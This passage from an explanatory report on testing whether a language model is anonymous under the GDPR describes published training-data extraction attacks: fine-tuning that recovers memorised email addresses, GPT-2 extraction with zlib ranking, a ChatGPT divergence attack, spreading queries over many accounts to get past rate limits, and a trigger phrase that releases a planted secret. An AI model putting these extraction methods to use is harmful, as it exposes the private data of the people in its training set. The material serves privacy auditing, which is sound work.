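The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR has a nearly identical Recital 26. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends starting from an imaginary "motivated intruder". The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this person as reasonably competent and able to use resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder also makes enquiries, for instance by questioning people who know the target or advertising for them to come forward. The ICO has been reviewing this guidance since a new data law took effect in June 2025, so the details may change.

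The intruder was once assumed to be weaker. *De-anonymisation* (2021), a post on the legal blog The Data Brief, describes someone with everyday tools, no special hacking skills and no inclination to burgle or spy. In its current guidance, the ICO expects that an intruder may well use specialist knowledge or equipment, or commit crimes, if the data are valuable enough. It names financial data as one type that calls for assuming a stronger intruder, and Orlik's payment history seems to qualify.

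The British intruder and the EDPB's relevant entities differ in several ways that would change a test. The intruder is always assumed to want to identify someone. This assumption rules out the "who would bother?" objection, but a test built only around the intruder would miss the clerk's accident.

The ICO and the EDPB also start from different levels of skill. The ICO starts with a reasonably competent person and assumes more skill as the data become more valuable. The EDPB starts with whoever can get the data and asks what they could do themselves or hire someone to do. Suppose a courier company publishes the weights of a model trained on routine delivery notes. The ICO's basic intruder would try some prompts and search the web. Under the EDPB's approach, the tester would also have to consider someone who pays a specialist to fine-tune the model. The two approaches differ less than this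 example suggests, because the EDPB also weighs the value of the data against the cost of the attack.

The ICO and the EDPB also treat personal knowledge differently. The ICO advises assessors to look first at recorded information and established facts, because it is easier to show that a document is available than that somebody knows something. It says an assessor needs a reasonable basis, not a mere possibility, to find a significant risk from personal knowledge. It also considers doctors and financial advisers unlikely intruders if professional rules clearly bind them. The EDPB lists partners and neighbours alongside other possible attackers. It also includes intelligence agencies, which are not among the ICO's examples of intruders: journalists, estranged partners, stalkers, industrial spies and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation.

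The intruder test also fits AI models poorly because it was designed for someone who already has the anonymised data and wants to know whom they describe. Someone attacking the supplier's model first has to extract a record from it. The electoral roll may help them write a better prompt, but otherwise it only helps with identification, such as finding out who lives at 14 Millrace Lane. The adversary model should therefore state the attacker's skill at extraction and identification separately. An attacker who starts from Orlik's name needs only to be skilled at extraction.

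Some of the ICO's questions about the intruder are still useful for deciding what side information the attacker should have. What is the intruder's relationship to the target? Is the intruder looking for one particular person or for anyone? Does the intruder already know that the target is in the data?

### Query services and released weights

The supplier controls access more directly than any other parameter. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) compares, from a tester's point of view, the two main ways of offering a model. The researchers, who work at the Swedish research institute RISE, developed the paper from their reply to the EDPB's consultation.

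In a query service for registered users, the provider decides who may send prompts, how many they may send, and what the answers contain. The attacker may not know how the model is built, and has to estimate from its answers what someone with the weights could read off. A test can copy these conditions by using the same answer format and query limit. But Brännvall and colleagues warn that an attacker can get around the limit by spreading queries over many accounts, so the tested attacker may need more queries than a single user is allowed. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in its complaint about the copying of Claude, which shows that this can happen on a large scale. Showing users only the model's final answer, without its probabilities, lowers the risk of extraction but does not remove it.

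If the service is open to the public, the same limits apply to every user, but the provider no longer knows who the users are. Brännvall and colleagues think this may call for the EDPB's simplified approach, which assumes a single attacker who combines every advantage. For the supplier, that would mean testing the public chat window with everything Orlik's former partner knows, even if the supplier doesn't know whether he uses the service.

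None of these limits apply once the weights are released. Anyone who has the weights can run any number of queries on their own computer, inspect the parameters and train the model further. A business partner who receives the weights under contract can do the same, and may later acquire new side information, for example from somebody else's data breach. Even after a provider shuts down a query service, users keep the answers they received and can combine them with data that becomes available years later.

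To prepare for such developments, Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing released weights against a stronger attacker than the developer expects. They add that such a test would account for an attacker with more information or resources, but perhaps not one with a better method.

The draft guidelines do not say whether the data under assessment are the model's weights or its answers. The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests that both count, since it has a separate condition for direct extraction. CNIL also separates the model from the system around it. It says that if a model is not anonymous, its provider can consider building it into a system with robust safeguards to make re-identification less likely. It is safer for the supplier to test both the chat window and the weights, and to report the results separately.

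### Fine-tuning as a means of extraction

Fine-tuning can bring back personal data that a model no longer gives in answer to direct questions. Models tend to lose some of what they learned early in training as they learn other things, but Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Janus Interface* that an attacker can recover some of it. They fine-tuned models on a few pairs of names and email addresses from the earlier training data, then asked for other people's addresses. With ten such pairs, they recovered nearly 70% of the email addresses they sought from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current commercial model. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and did not have access to the model's weights.

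This attacker needs some genuine records to start with. A more recent experiment weakens the objection, which a supplier might raise, that no realistic attacker has any. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron, the American energy company whose internal emails became public after its collapse. They trained six small open models on such pairs and then on unrelated text, after which the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. They then fine-tuned the models on examples that the models had generated themselves, without supplying any genuine record. Before and after this fine-tuning, they asked the models for the addresses of 100 target people.

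The number of addresses recovered rose in all six models, by 6 to 21. The largest increase was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63. The attacker did not need to know whom to look for. When the fine-tuning examples used only names of people outside both the training pairs and the targets, recovery in GPT-2 Medium still rose from 42 to about 57.

The model could have guessed some of these addresses rather than recalled them, since company email addresses follow patterns, and fine-tuning might have only improved its guesses. To check this, Li and colleagues applied the same changes to a matching model that had not been trained on the 100 targets. It got 13 addresses right both before and after the changes, so in this experiment fine-tuning helped only the model that had been trained on the targets. If guessing would produce 13 correct addresses, the exposed model revealed 29 beyond guesswork under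 ordinary prompts and 50 after fine-tuning, and a test with ordinary prompts alone would have missed about two-fifths of the leak.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to the supplier's model. The six models had at most about 4 billion parameters, and the main experiments all used Enron addresses. When the researchers replaced these with random pairings, which have no pattern to exploit, the effect shrank sharply. Orlik's email address may well resemble her name, but her customer number does not, so this attack might recover only the address. The attack also achieved almost nothing after "unlearning", a further round of training meant to suppress specific information. In one such model, recovery rose from 71% to 71.3%, and in another, with stronger unlearning, it stayed at 32%.

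The effect extends beyond email addresses. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that GPT-4o reproduced passages from a book word for word after fine-tuning, whereas the unmodified model had only written text with the same plot. The adversary model should therefore include fine-tuning for a weights release and for any query service that lets customers fine-tune. If a service offers no fine-tuning, the supplier can exclude it as impossible for ordinary users, but not for someone who has stolen the weights.

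### AI makes identification cheaper

Suppose the supplier's model outputs an unnamed customer's complaint that mentions a job at the harbour, a recent move and a rare breed of dog. A patient investigator might work out who wrote it. Until recently, the supplier could have argued that identifying the customer would take a disproportionate amount of work.

That argument is now much harder to make. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent, a language model that can search the web and decide what to look up next, to identify people from their writing. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed direct identifiers such as names and links, and gave the agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them. When it named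 someone, it was right about 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, while the researchers estimate that the same work could take a person hours.

The researchers also tested the agent on people whose identities they did not know in advance. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The agent worked on 33 of these interviews and, as far as the researchers could verify by hand, identified nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly.

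For a larger test, the researchers built a separate system to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set cautiously enough that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the owners. An older method without language models, adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings, found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues attribute this to the lower cost of following up clues, not to an ability to spot clues that a skilled investigator would miss. This matters legally because cost and time are among the factors in Recital 26. An agent can do for thousands of people the kind of reading that identified the scientist in *OC v Commission*.

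The success rates probably overstate the danger to more careful people. Users who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile made little effort to hide their identity, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes them easier to find. The amount of text also matters. In an experiment that matched people by the films they discussed on Reddit, the system found 3.1% of those with one film in common between their two sets of posts, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. One sentence that a model leaks about a customer gives an agent much less information than years of forum posts.

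These experiments are relevant to the attacker's second job and to the collection of side information before an attack, but none of them extracted anything from a model's training data. A tester should therefore assume that any attacker, including a stranger with no training, can find whatever is public about Orlik and identify people about as well as a competent investigator. Her customer number is not public, so to get it the attacker still has to know her, know someone who does, or break in somewhere.

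### Four attackers to test

The profiles below would cover most of what the supplier needs, but it does not have to run all of them in every case. If the model stays in-house, the supplier can skip the second and third unless outsiders can realistically reach it. If the supplier publishes the weights, the fourth matters most, because someone with the weights can do everything a chat user can. In that case, the supplier should also give the fourth attacker the third's side information, since Orlik's former partner can download the model like anyone else.

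| Attacker | Access | Side information | Skill | Resources | Legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk with no motive | In-house query service | The customer file on the desk | Ordinary use | One account, normal working time | EDPB opinion, para 43 (data obtained "intentionally or not"); EDPB draft guidelines, para 31 (accident and negligence) |
| Stranger with an AI agent | Public query service | Anything public | Simple prompting for extraction; an investigator's skill for identification | Modest sums, several accounts | *OC v Commission*; EDPB draft guidelines, paras 30 and 93 (journalists; AI and the cost of gathering information) |
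| Acquaintance with hired help | Public query service, with fine-tuning if the provider offers it | Name, address, customer number | A specialist's | The specialist's fee, many accounts | EDPB draft guidelines, paras 28 and 30 (hired third parties; partners, friends and neighbours) |
| Holder of the weights | Full copy, including fine-tuning | Large datasets, public or stolen | An expert's | Own or rented computing power, no limit on queries | EDPB opinion, paras 42–44 (unintended third parties; direct access); EDPB draft guidelines, paras 30, 33 and 89 (criminals; unlawful means; public data) |

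## What counts as a successful extraction

The adversary model defines what the tested attacker can do. The tester must also define the success event, which is what the attacker has to achieve, and this choice can reverse the result. Suppose the energy supplier's model outputs that Jana Orlik lives at 41 Millrace Lane and is behind with her bills. The street is right and her payment history is roughly right, but the house number is wrong and the wording differs from her record. Only some published tests would count this as an extraction.

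### Four success events

**Verbatim completion** is the most common criterion. The tester splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether it produces the second part exactly. Testers usually set the software to pick the most probable token at every step, so each passage gets a single yes or no.

That single answer can mislead. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The most probable continuation from Llama 1 13B, an older Meta model, differs slightly from the book, so the usual test records a failure. But when its output is sampled, the same model produces the exact passage about one time in seven. A tester can calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities and count the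 extraction as successful if it exceeds a threshold. The paper uses one in a thousand, though how much such a probability matters depends on how many queries someone can make.

**Near-verbatim recovery** allows small differences from the original text. The tester chooses how to measure the distance between two texts and how much distance to accept. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which the tokens differ. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The probability of near-verbatim recovery is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations within the accepted distance. In the *Gatsby* example, three such continuations have a combined probability of about 36%, compared with 14% for the exact text. Among Wikipedia passages tested on the open model OLMo 2 32B, the share that counted as extractable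 rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near-verbatim matches were included. For some passages, the exact probability was zero and the near-verbatim probability was above 85%.

Counting edits works less well for personal data. Changing "two payments" to "2 payments" makes no difference to Orlik, but changing "14 Millrace Lane" to "41 Millrace Lane" sends her former partner to the wrong house. A tester should therefore accept differences in wording as long as the details that matter are correct.

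**Attribute recovery** does this directly. The attacker succeeds by learning a particular fact about a particular person, however the model words it. The tester lists the facts in advance, such as Orlik's address and her missed payments, and scores each one separately.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three ways an attacker can reach such a fact: giving the model the text that came just before the fact in training, asking about the person by name, and making a general request such as "please list some phone numbers". An attacker needs part of Orlik's letter to use the first method. Her former partner could use the second, and anyone could use the third.

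In **membership inference**, the attacker only has to determine whether a record was in the training data and does not have to extract any of the record from the model.

The table applies the first three events to different outputs. The prompt is always "Jana Orlik, customer number 407719, of", and the near-verbatim test allows two edits.

| Output | Verbatim | Near-verbatim | Address | Missed payments |
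|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 Millrace Lane, missed two payments in March" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "14 Millrace Lane, missed 2 payments in March" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "41 Millrace Lane, missed two payments in March" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Millrace Lane; she has fallen behind with her bills" | No | No | Street only | In substance |

### Which events matter under the No Inference criterion

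Attribute recovery best fits the EDPB's No Inference criterion, which concerns specific and meaningful conclusions about a person. Orlik's address is such a conclusion if the model gives it because of her own data rather than a general pattern.

A verbatim completion may be irrelevant to the criterion. For example, a model may reproduce a software licence from its training data, but the licence concerns no individual. The last output in the table discloses something about Orlik but would score zero on a verbatim test. A supplier that reports only a verbatim rate could therefore overstate or understate the disclosure of personal data.

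Membership inference always concerns a particular record, but whether it affects the person depends on the dataset. It reveals a debt if the dataset consists of letters to customers in arrears, but would usually reveal very little if the dataset is a large web crawl. Still, the EDPB warns that membership inference can be a first step towards other inferences, so a tester should not ignore it just because it looks harmless.

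### With and without one person's data

Suppose someone asks the supplier's model which town Jana Orlik lives in, and it correctly answers "Eastmere". The model may have memorised this from her letters, or it may have defaulted to the town where most customers live.

The EDPB gives three ways to find out whether an inference about a person came from that person's data. Ideally, the assessor traces how the inference is drawn, but this is rarely practical for a language model because nobody can identify the weights that hold a given fact. The second way is to compare two versions of the model, one made with the person's data and one without. The third, for cases where the original data no longer exist, is to try to show that the same conclusion could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population at large.

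In the EDPB's notation for the comparison, D is the original dataset and A is the process that turns it into whatever the organisation releases. For the supplier, D is the collection of letters, A is the training, and A(D) is the finished model. D′ is D without any data relating to Orlik, and A(D′) is the model that the same training produces from D′. If an inference about Orlik works equally well with both models, it cannot depend on her data, because A(D′) was trained without it.

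Suppose 70% of the supplier's customers live in Eastmere. The supplier retrains the model without Orlik's data, then asks both the original and the retrained model many times which town she lives in. If both answer "Eastmere" about 70% of the time, the correct answer reflects where customers generally live, and the tester should not count it as an extraction.

Now suppose Orlik lives in Corran, a village with 1% of the customers. The model trained without her data outputs "Corran" 1% of the time, and the model trained with them outputs it 60% of the time. Her data explain the difference, so this is an extraction.

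A rise from 70% to 74% would be harder to judge. In a footnote, the EDPB says that the inference should produce a significantly different belief about the person, one that an action could depend on, but it gives no percentage. A debt collector looking for Orlik would probably start in Eastmere at either probability.

For this comparison, D′ must exclude everything that relates to Orlik, including a neighbour's letter that complains about her. Training involves randomness, so two models trained on identical data will differ a little. The tester therefore needs several models trained with her data and several trained without it to judge which differences are likely to be due to chance. The supplier has to do this before it deletes the letters.

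Retraining does not remove what a model can infer about a person from her relatives' data. If the letters of Orlik's brother stay in D′, both models may infer her town from his. Such comparisons rest on the principle that a dataset does not violate the privacy of people outside it, but Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, apply this only to people who are *independent* of those in the dataset. Orlik is not independent of her brother, so the principle does not cover her, and an inference that depends on one relative is hardly knowledge about the population at large.

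Retraining a large model for every person would be far too expensive. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, show how to test many people at once. They trained pairs of models on the same English text and inserted extra passages, including short biographies, into the training data of one model in each pair. They randomly chose how often each biography appeared, from never to 256 times. The biographies that never appeared show what a model can guess about people absent from its training data. The supplier could likewise leave out a random group of customers and compare the model's answers about them with its answers about the rest.

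This gives an average for a group, but the legal standard protects each individual. If one customer's record is unusual enough to stand out, the supplier should still retrain the model without it, which is practical when the fine-tuning set is small.

The supplier should not use the general model from before fine-tuning as A(D′). That model was not trained on any of the letters, so it has not learned that most customers live in Eastmere. The fine-tuned model would be better at guessing Orlik's town even if her own letters had been left out, and the tester would mistake the effect of the other customers' letters for a leak from hers.

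A poor baseline can make an attack look more successful than it is. Francis and Wagner describe a study of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The researchers found that an attack on the model inferred a patient attribute 22% more precisely than a guess based only on how common each value was. The improvement was just 3% when measured against a better baseline, which was the same attack on patients outside the training data. Francis and Wagner conclude that the researchers had misjudged the privacy risk. In their simpler example, an attacker who says that every construction worker in a dataset is male may be right 98% of the time without having learned anything about any of them.

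### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Even an inference that depends on someone's data may be useless to an attacker who cannot recognise it. The EDPB requires the result of an identification technique to be close enough, and the attacker to be confident enough in the circumstances, to tell the person apart from others and treat them differently. It does not require the technique to be perfectly accurate or certain.

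In Example 20 of the draft guidelines, an attacker uses a dataset about a large organisation to infer the salaries of all its employees. The inference succeeds for only one employee, and the attacker can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that the technique has not identified anyone and does not violate the No Inference criterion.

Whether an extraction succeeds depends on whether the attacker can pick out the correct answer. Suppose an attacker asks the supplier's model for the addresses of 1,000 customers and receives 1,000 plausible addresses, but only Orlik's is correct. If all the answers look equally credible, the attacker has no more reason to believe hers than any other. The supplier could not rely on the low success rate alone, though, because the EDPB adds that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

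An attacker can often tell whether the model's answer is correct. The model may give Orlik's address every time while its answers about other customers keep changing. If the service shows token probabilities, those for Orlik's address may be much higher. The attacker may also be able to check an address against a public register or go there. For Orlik's former partner, even a list of ten addresses that includes the right one could be enough.

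A tester should therefore have the attacker rank the answers by confidence before seeing which are correct, then report accuracy both overall and among the top-ranked answers. Francis and Wagner point to an attack on Netflix film ratings in which the attackers were highly confident about only 2 of 50 targets. An average over all 50 would make such an attack look weak, even if both confident answers were right. In Francis and Wagner's experiments on moderately anonymised tables, measuring the share of people attacked along with accuracy changed the verdict from safe to at risk for over 25% of attacks.

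### The GPT-2 attack

Ranking was essential to the attack that made extraction from large language models a practical concern. Earlier attacks had either worked only on small models in artificial conditions or required the attacker to know the secret already. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. They used only the model's outputs and probabilities, and did not target any particular person.

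"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" first used GPT-2 to generate 600,000 passages of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt, a third used a setting that made the opening words more varied, and a third began with a few words of web text. The next step was to find the memorised passages among them.

Simply choosing the passages to which GPT-2 assigned the highest probability worked badly. It turned up the numbers from 1 to 100 and "I love you" repeated many times, which are probable without being memorised from any particular document. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for passages whose probability under GPT-2 was unusually high compared with a second measure. For some rankings, this was the passage's probability under a smaller version of GPT-2, which has less capacity to memorise rare text. For another, it was the passage's compressed size using zlib, an ordinary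 file-compression program that compresses repetitive text very well. A passage that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses poorly is a good candidate for memorisation.

They ranked each of the three sets in six ways and selected 100 passages from near the top of each ranking, which made 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for matches, then asked OpenAI to check the candidates against the training data, and confirmed 604 (33.5%) as memorised. The best combination used web text as a starting point and zlib for ranking, and 67% of its candidates were memorised, compared with 3% for the worst combination.

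So an attacker using the best combination would have had good reason to believe any given candidate, unlike the one in Example 20. Whether 67% confidence is enough under the EDPB's draft depends on what the attacker could do with the answer.

The count also depends heavily on how success is defined. All 604 passages were verbatim training text, but most were material such as news, log files and licences. Only 46 non-news passages named individuals, and 32 passages contained contact details, half of them for businesses. For the legal test, one passage that gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number matters more than hundreds of licences.

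The 604 passages also do not measure how much GPT-2 had memorised. Carlini and colleagues examined only 1,800 of 600,000 outputs, and their checks could confirm memorised passages but not reveal any they had missed.

### Memorisation and extraction can come apart

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the probability a model assigns to a training record does not determine whether anyone can extract that record, so measuring the probability cannot replace an attack. A model can memorise a secret that nobody can extract, and an attacker can extract a secret even when the model assigns no higher probability to the secret's own record.

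Suppose Orlik's letter contains a 20-digit meter number. Without her letter, the model gives each possible digit a probability of 10%. After training on it, the model gives 50% to the true digit and 50% to one wrong digit in each position. The true number is now far more probable than before, so any measurement of its probability shows memorisation. But two options in each of 20 positions make about a million equally probable numbers, and the model provides no way to tell which is right. In the terms of the EDPB's draft, an attacker who already has the number might confirm that the letter was in the training data, but one trying to learn the number would have to guess among all million.

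Che and colleagues built a smaller version of this, with 256 equally probable candidates, in a model with 410 million parameters. A detector using the model's probabilities perfectly separated the true secret from text the model had not seen. But an attacker allowed 16 guesses found the secret in only one of 16 trials, as expected from chance. Nobody knows whether ordinary training ever produces such a pattern.

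Suppose instead that someone who controls the training teaches the model to output the meter number after an unrelated code phrase. If a tester enters the opening of Orlik's letter, the model does not produce the number, and the number looks no more probable there than before. Yet anyone who knows the phrase can extract it. Che and colleagues did nearly this by fine-tuning two models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The code phrase produced the secret at least 98% of the time, and the secret's normal opening essentially never did. The secret's own probability could still rise a little in the fine-tuned models, whereas it stays exactly the same in the mathematical construction.

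This second case requires an unusual attacker, because adding documents to somebody else's training data is not enough. But both cases support the same definition of success. The EDPB's test is about what people can obtain from a model, so an evaluation should count what the attacker obtains, and use memorisation scores to decide which records to attack.

### Hard cases

**The prompt can contain part of the answer.** If an attacker asks for the email address of Jana Orlik at a company whose addresses all follow the same pattern, the model can work it out from the question. To measure how much this affects test results, Luo and colleagues took email addresses and phone numbers from the training data of three multilingual models, prompted each model with the 100 tokens before each target, and calculated how much of the target was already in the prompt.

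The largest model completed about 1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. The overlap between prompt and answer averaged 90% for the email addresses it got right and 50% for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the figures were 85% and 18%. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to nearly zero in all 32 languages they tested. They conclude that cues in the prompt explain previously reported leaks of personal details better than memorisation does.

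That conclusion seems too broad, because the models had at most 13 billion parameters and the attacks did not include fine-tuning. In their Enron email experiments, Li and colleagues also tested names and addresses taken from separate fields of each message, so that the names were not simply derived from the addresses. Fine-tuning still raised recovery from 27% to about 78%. The names and addresses may well still have resembled each other, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for all real data.

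A model may have memorised an address that it could also have guessed, so overlap is a reason to compare the model with one trained without the record. A tester should also count only information that the attacker did not already have. If Orlik's former partner types in the first five digits of her customer number and the model supplies the sixth, only the sixth digit counts, and a random guess would get it right one time in ten.

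**The model can be right by chance.** Che and colleagues planted artificial secrets, called canaries, in training data and measured how often someone could guess them without access to the trained model. Guessing reproduced 32.1% of the easy canaries and none of 39 harder ones. A tester who planted only easy canaries could mistake guesses for leaks. For example, "missed two payments" is easy to guess, while a 20-digit meter number is hard.

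A lucky guess is not an extraction, but a sentence about Orlik's payments can still be personal data. In the same way, the conclusion that Connor likes green is information about Connor. So the supplier might show that its model is anonymous and still have duties under the GDPR for how it handles the model's answers.

Carlini and colleagues extracted a person's contact details from GPT-2 and regard this as a privacy problem, even though the details were already public. The person had published them for a software project, and the model can reproduce them in a context for which that person never intended them. Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly because its training data came from the public web, so they would reveal nothing secret.

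The GDPR's definition of personal data has no exception for public information. The EDPB excludes conclusions that could be drawn from general knowledge or from data about the population at large. It uses the latter term to mean information extrapolated from a sample and no longer connected to individuals, which does not describe one person's phone number on a web page. The draft does not define general knowledge, so it is less clear whether the exclusion covers a famous politician's birthplace.

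The tester should count public details about ordinary people as extractions, but report them separately because they may do less harm. The tester should also switch off web search. Otherwise the model may find a phone number online, which is not evidence of what its training data contains.

**The statement is false.** Suppose the model outputs that Orlik missed five payments, when her record mentions two. The tester should not count "five" as a successful recovery unless it is close enough to the true number. The EDPB asks only for a sufficiently close result, and a landlord who wants to know whether Orlik pays her bills will treat two missed payments and five much the same. The tester should decide how close is close enough before seeing the answers. If the same answer gives Orlik's correct address, the address still counts.

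If a model entirely invents a statement about a person, the statement can harm her but is not evidence that the model holds her data. A false statement can still be personal data, since the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. An extraction evaluation does not measure how often a model makes false statements about people, so the supplier needs a separate test for that.

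### Why copyright cases answer a different question

Courts in copyright disputes have also considered what a model's outputs prove about its weights. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions within about a week of each other.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that OpenAI infringed copyright both by storing the lyrics in its models' parameters and by reproducing them in answers, as the law firm CMS reports in *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. According to PwC's *LG München*, the court established memorisation by comparing the outputs with the lyrics in the training data, and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (law firm MME, 2026), and the appeal was still pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026).

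The picture agency Getty Images argued in the High Court in London that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge disagreed, finding that the model's weights do not store the photographs and are purely the product of patterns learned in training. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* explains that Getty received permission to appeal because no court had previously considered how the phrase "infringing copy" applies to an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

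The London judge's reasoning resembles the Hamburg authority's view that language models store no personal data. But the London court had different evidence from the court in the GEMA case. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* notes that Getty apparently could not show clearly memorised outputs, whereas GEMA could. Getty had also dropped its claim about the training itself.

In both cases, the courts had to decide whether the model or its output contained a copy of a protected work, not whether the model was anonymous under the GDPR. Anonymity depends on whether someone can obtain information about a person, regardless of the wording. A model that paraphrases Orlik's letter may disclose her debt without copying any of the letter's protected expression, while reciting a song may reveal nothing about anyone's private life.

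The Munich court could rule out chance from the lyrics alone, because nobody produces a whole song by accident. A tester cannot rule out chance this way for facts as short as "14 Millrace Lane" or "Eastmere", and has to find out what the model would have answered without Orlik's data.

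## How many queries the attacker should be given

Once the tester has decided what counts as an extraction, the result depends on how many queries the attacker may make. The law sets no query budget, so a supplier could make a leaky model look anonymous by allowing only a few queries.

### Why a single attempt understates the risk

Many extraction tests allow one attempt per record and use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Such a test can miss text that sampling would reveal, as with the passage from *The Great Gatsby*.

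Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) trace one such failure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave Pythia 12B, an open research model, 50 tokens from its training data and compared its output with the next 50. The first 36 tokens were right. At the 37th, the model ranked the true token second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling sometimes picks the second-ranked token, and the true token then ranks first for the rest of the passage. Sampling produces all 50 tokens correctly with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

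Of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, a smaller version of the model. With enough sampled attempts, the figure rose to 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 3.07% to 16.07%.

An attacker might eventually produce any text by chance with enough attempts, so Hayes and colleagues also tested Pythia 2.8B on emails that weren't in its training data. For 4.4% of the training passages, each had at least a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts, compared with only 0.3% of passages from the other emails.

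Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needs more than 169 attempts per passage to match the greedy result if the required probability of success is 99.9%. So if the supplier's chat window always samples and allows only ten queries, a greedy test may show more extraction than users could achieve. If users can switch sampling off, the tester should include a greedy attempt, which takes only one query.

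### The chance of success over many attempts

Let q be the chance that a single attempt extracts the record. The attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

Hayes and colleagues call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. To find out how many attempts an attacker needs, set the expression equal to p and solve for n:

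n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose again that the energy supplier's model gives Jana Orlik's address once in a thousand attempts, so q is 0.001. An attacker would need about 3,000 attempts (log 0.05 / log 0.999) to have a 95% chance of extracting it.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate q for an exact wording in a single pass, without sending 3,000 prompts. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. The supplier can therefore calculate q for every customer's record and work out how many attempts each would take. The query budget limits the imagined attacker but has little effect on the tester's workload. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a publicly available auditing tool from Meta that includes extraction attacks and lets the tester choose how the model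 samples.

The formula covers one prompt and one exact wording. Near-verbatim answers add to the chance of success, and a different prompt changes q.

The attacker must also pick out the right answer, and 3,000 attempts may produce hundreds of different addresses. A stranger who has to visit each one will spend far more on travel than on queries.

### What an attempt costs

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) is about leaks from a user's conversation, not from training data, but it gives a recent price for this kind of querying. The attack needed 2,000 to 4,000 queries to a public service. At list prices of 4 August 2026, more than 4,000 queries to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, cost $7.26, or less than a fifth of a cent each.

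The table uses a fifth of a cent as the price.

| Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Cost of the 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | $0.06 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | $0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | $6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | $60 |
| 1 in a million | about 693,000 | about 3 million | about $6,000 |

The price of a query varies widely with the model and the length of the text. In one of the book experiments described below, queries cost about 25 cents each. At that price, an attacker would pay about $750 for a 95% chance of getting Orlik's address.

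### What published attacks cost and yielded

The best-known price for extracting training data comes from *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) attacked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output matched long passages in a large collection of web text. The researchers then found a way to make the chatbot stop behaving like an assistant, and it produced training text about 150 times as often. They extracted more than 10,000 different passages for $200, or about two cents each. They also searched 15,000 outputs for personal data, and 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses.

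Nasr and colleagues were still extracting new sequences when the $200 ran out. They estimated that a larger budget would produce at least 1.5 million different 50-token sequences, and probably far more. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about it before publishing.

Their results also show how much extraction depends on the attacker's technique. They used ordinary prompts to ask ChatGPT to complete the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from it. It completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had produced all of them under the attack. A supplier may therefore learn less by allowing its attacker 100,000 ordinary prompts than by allowing 1,000 good ones.

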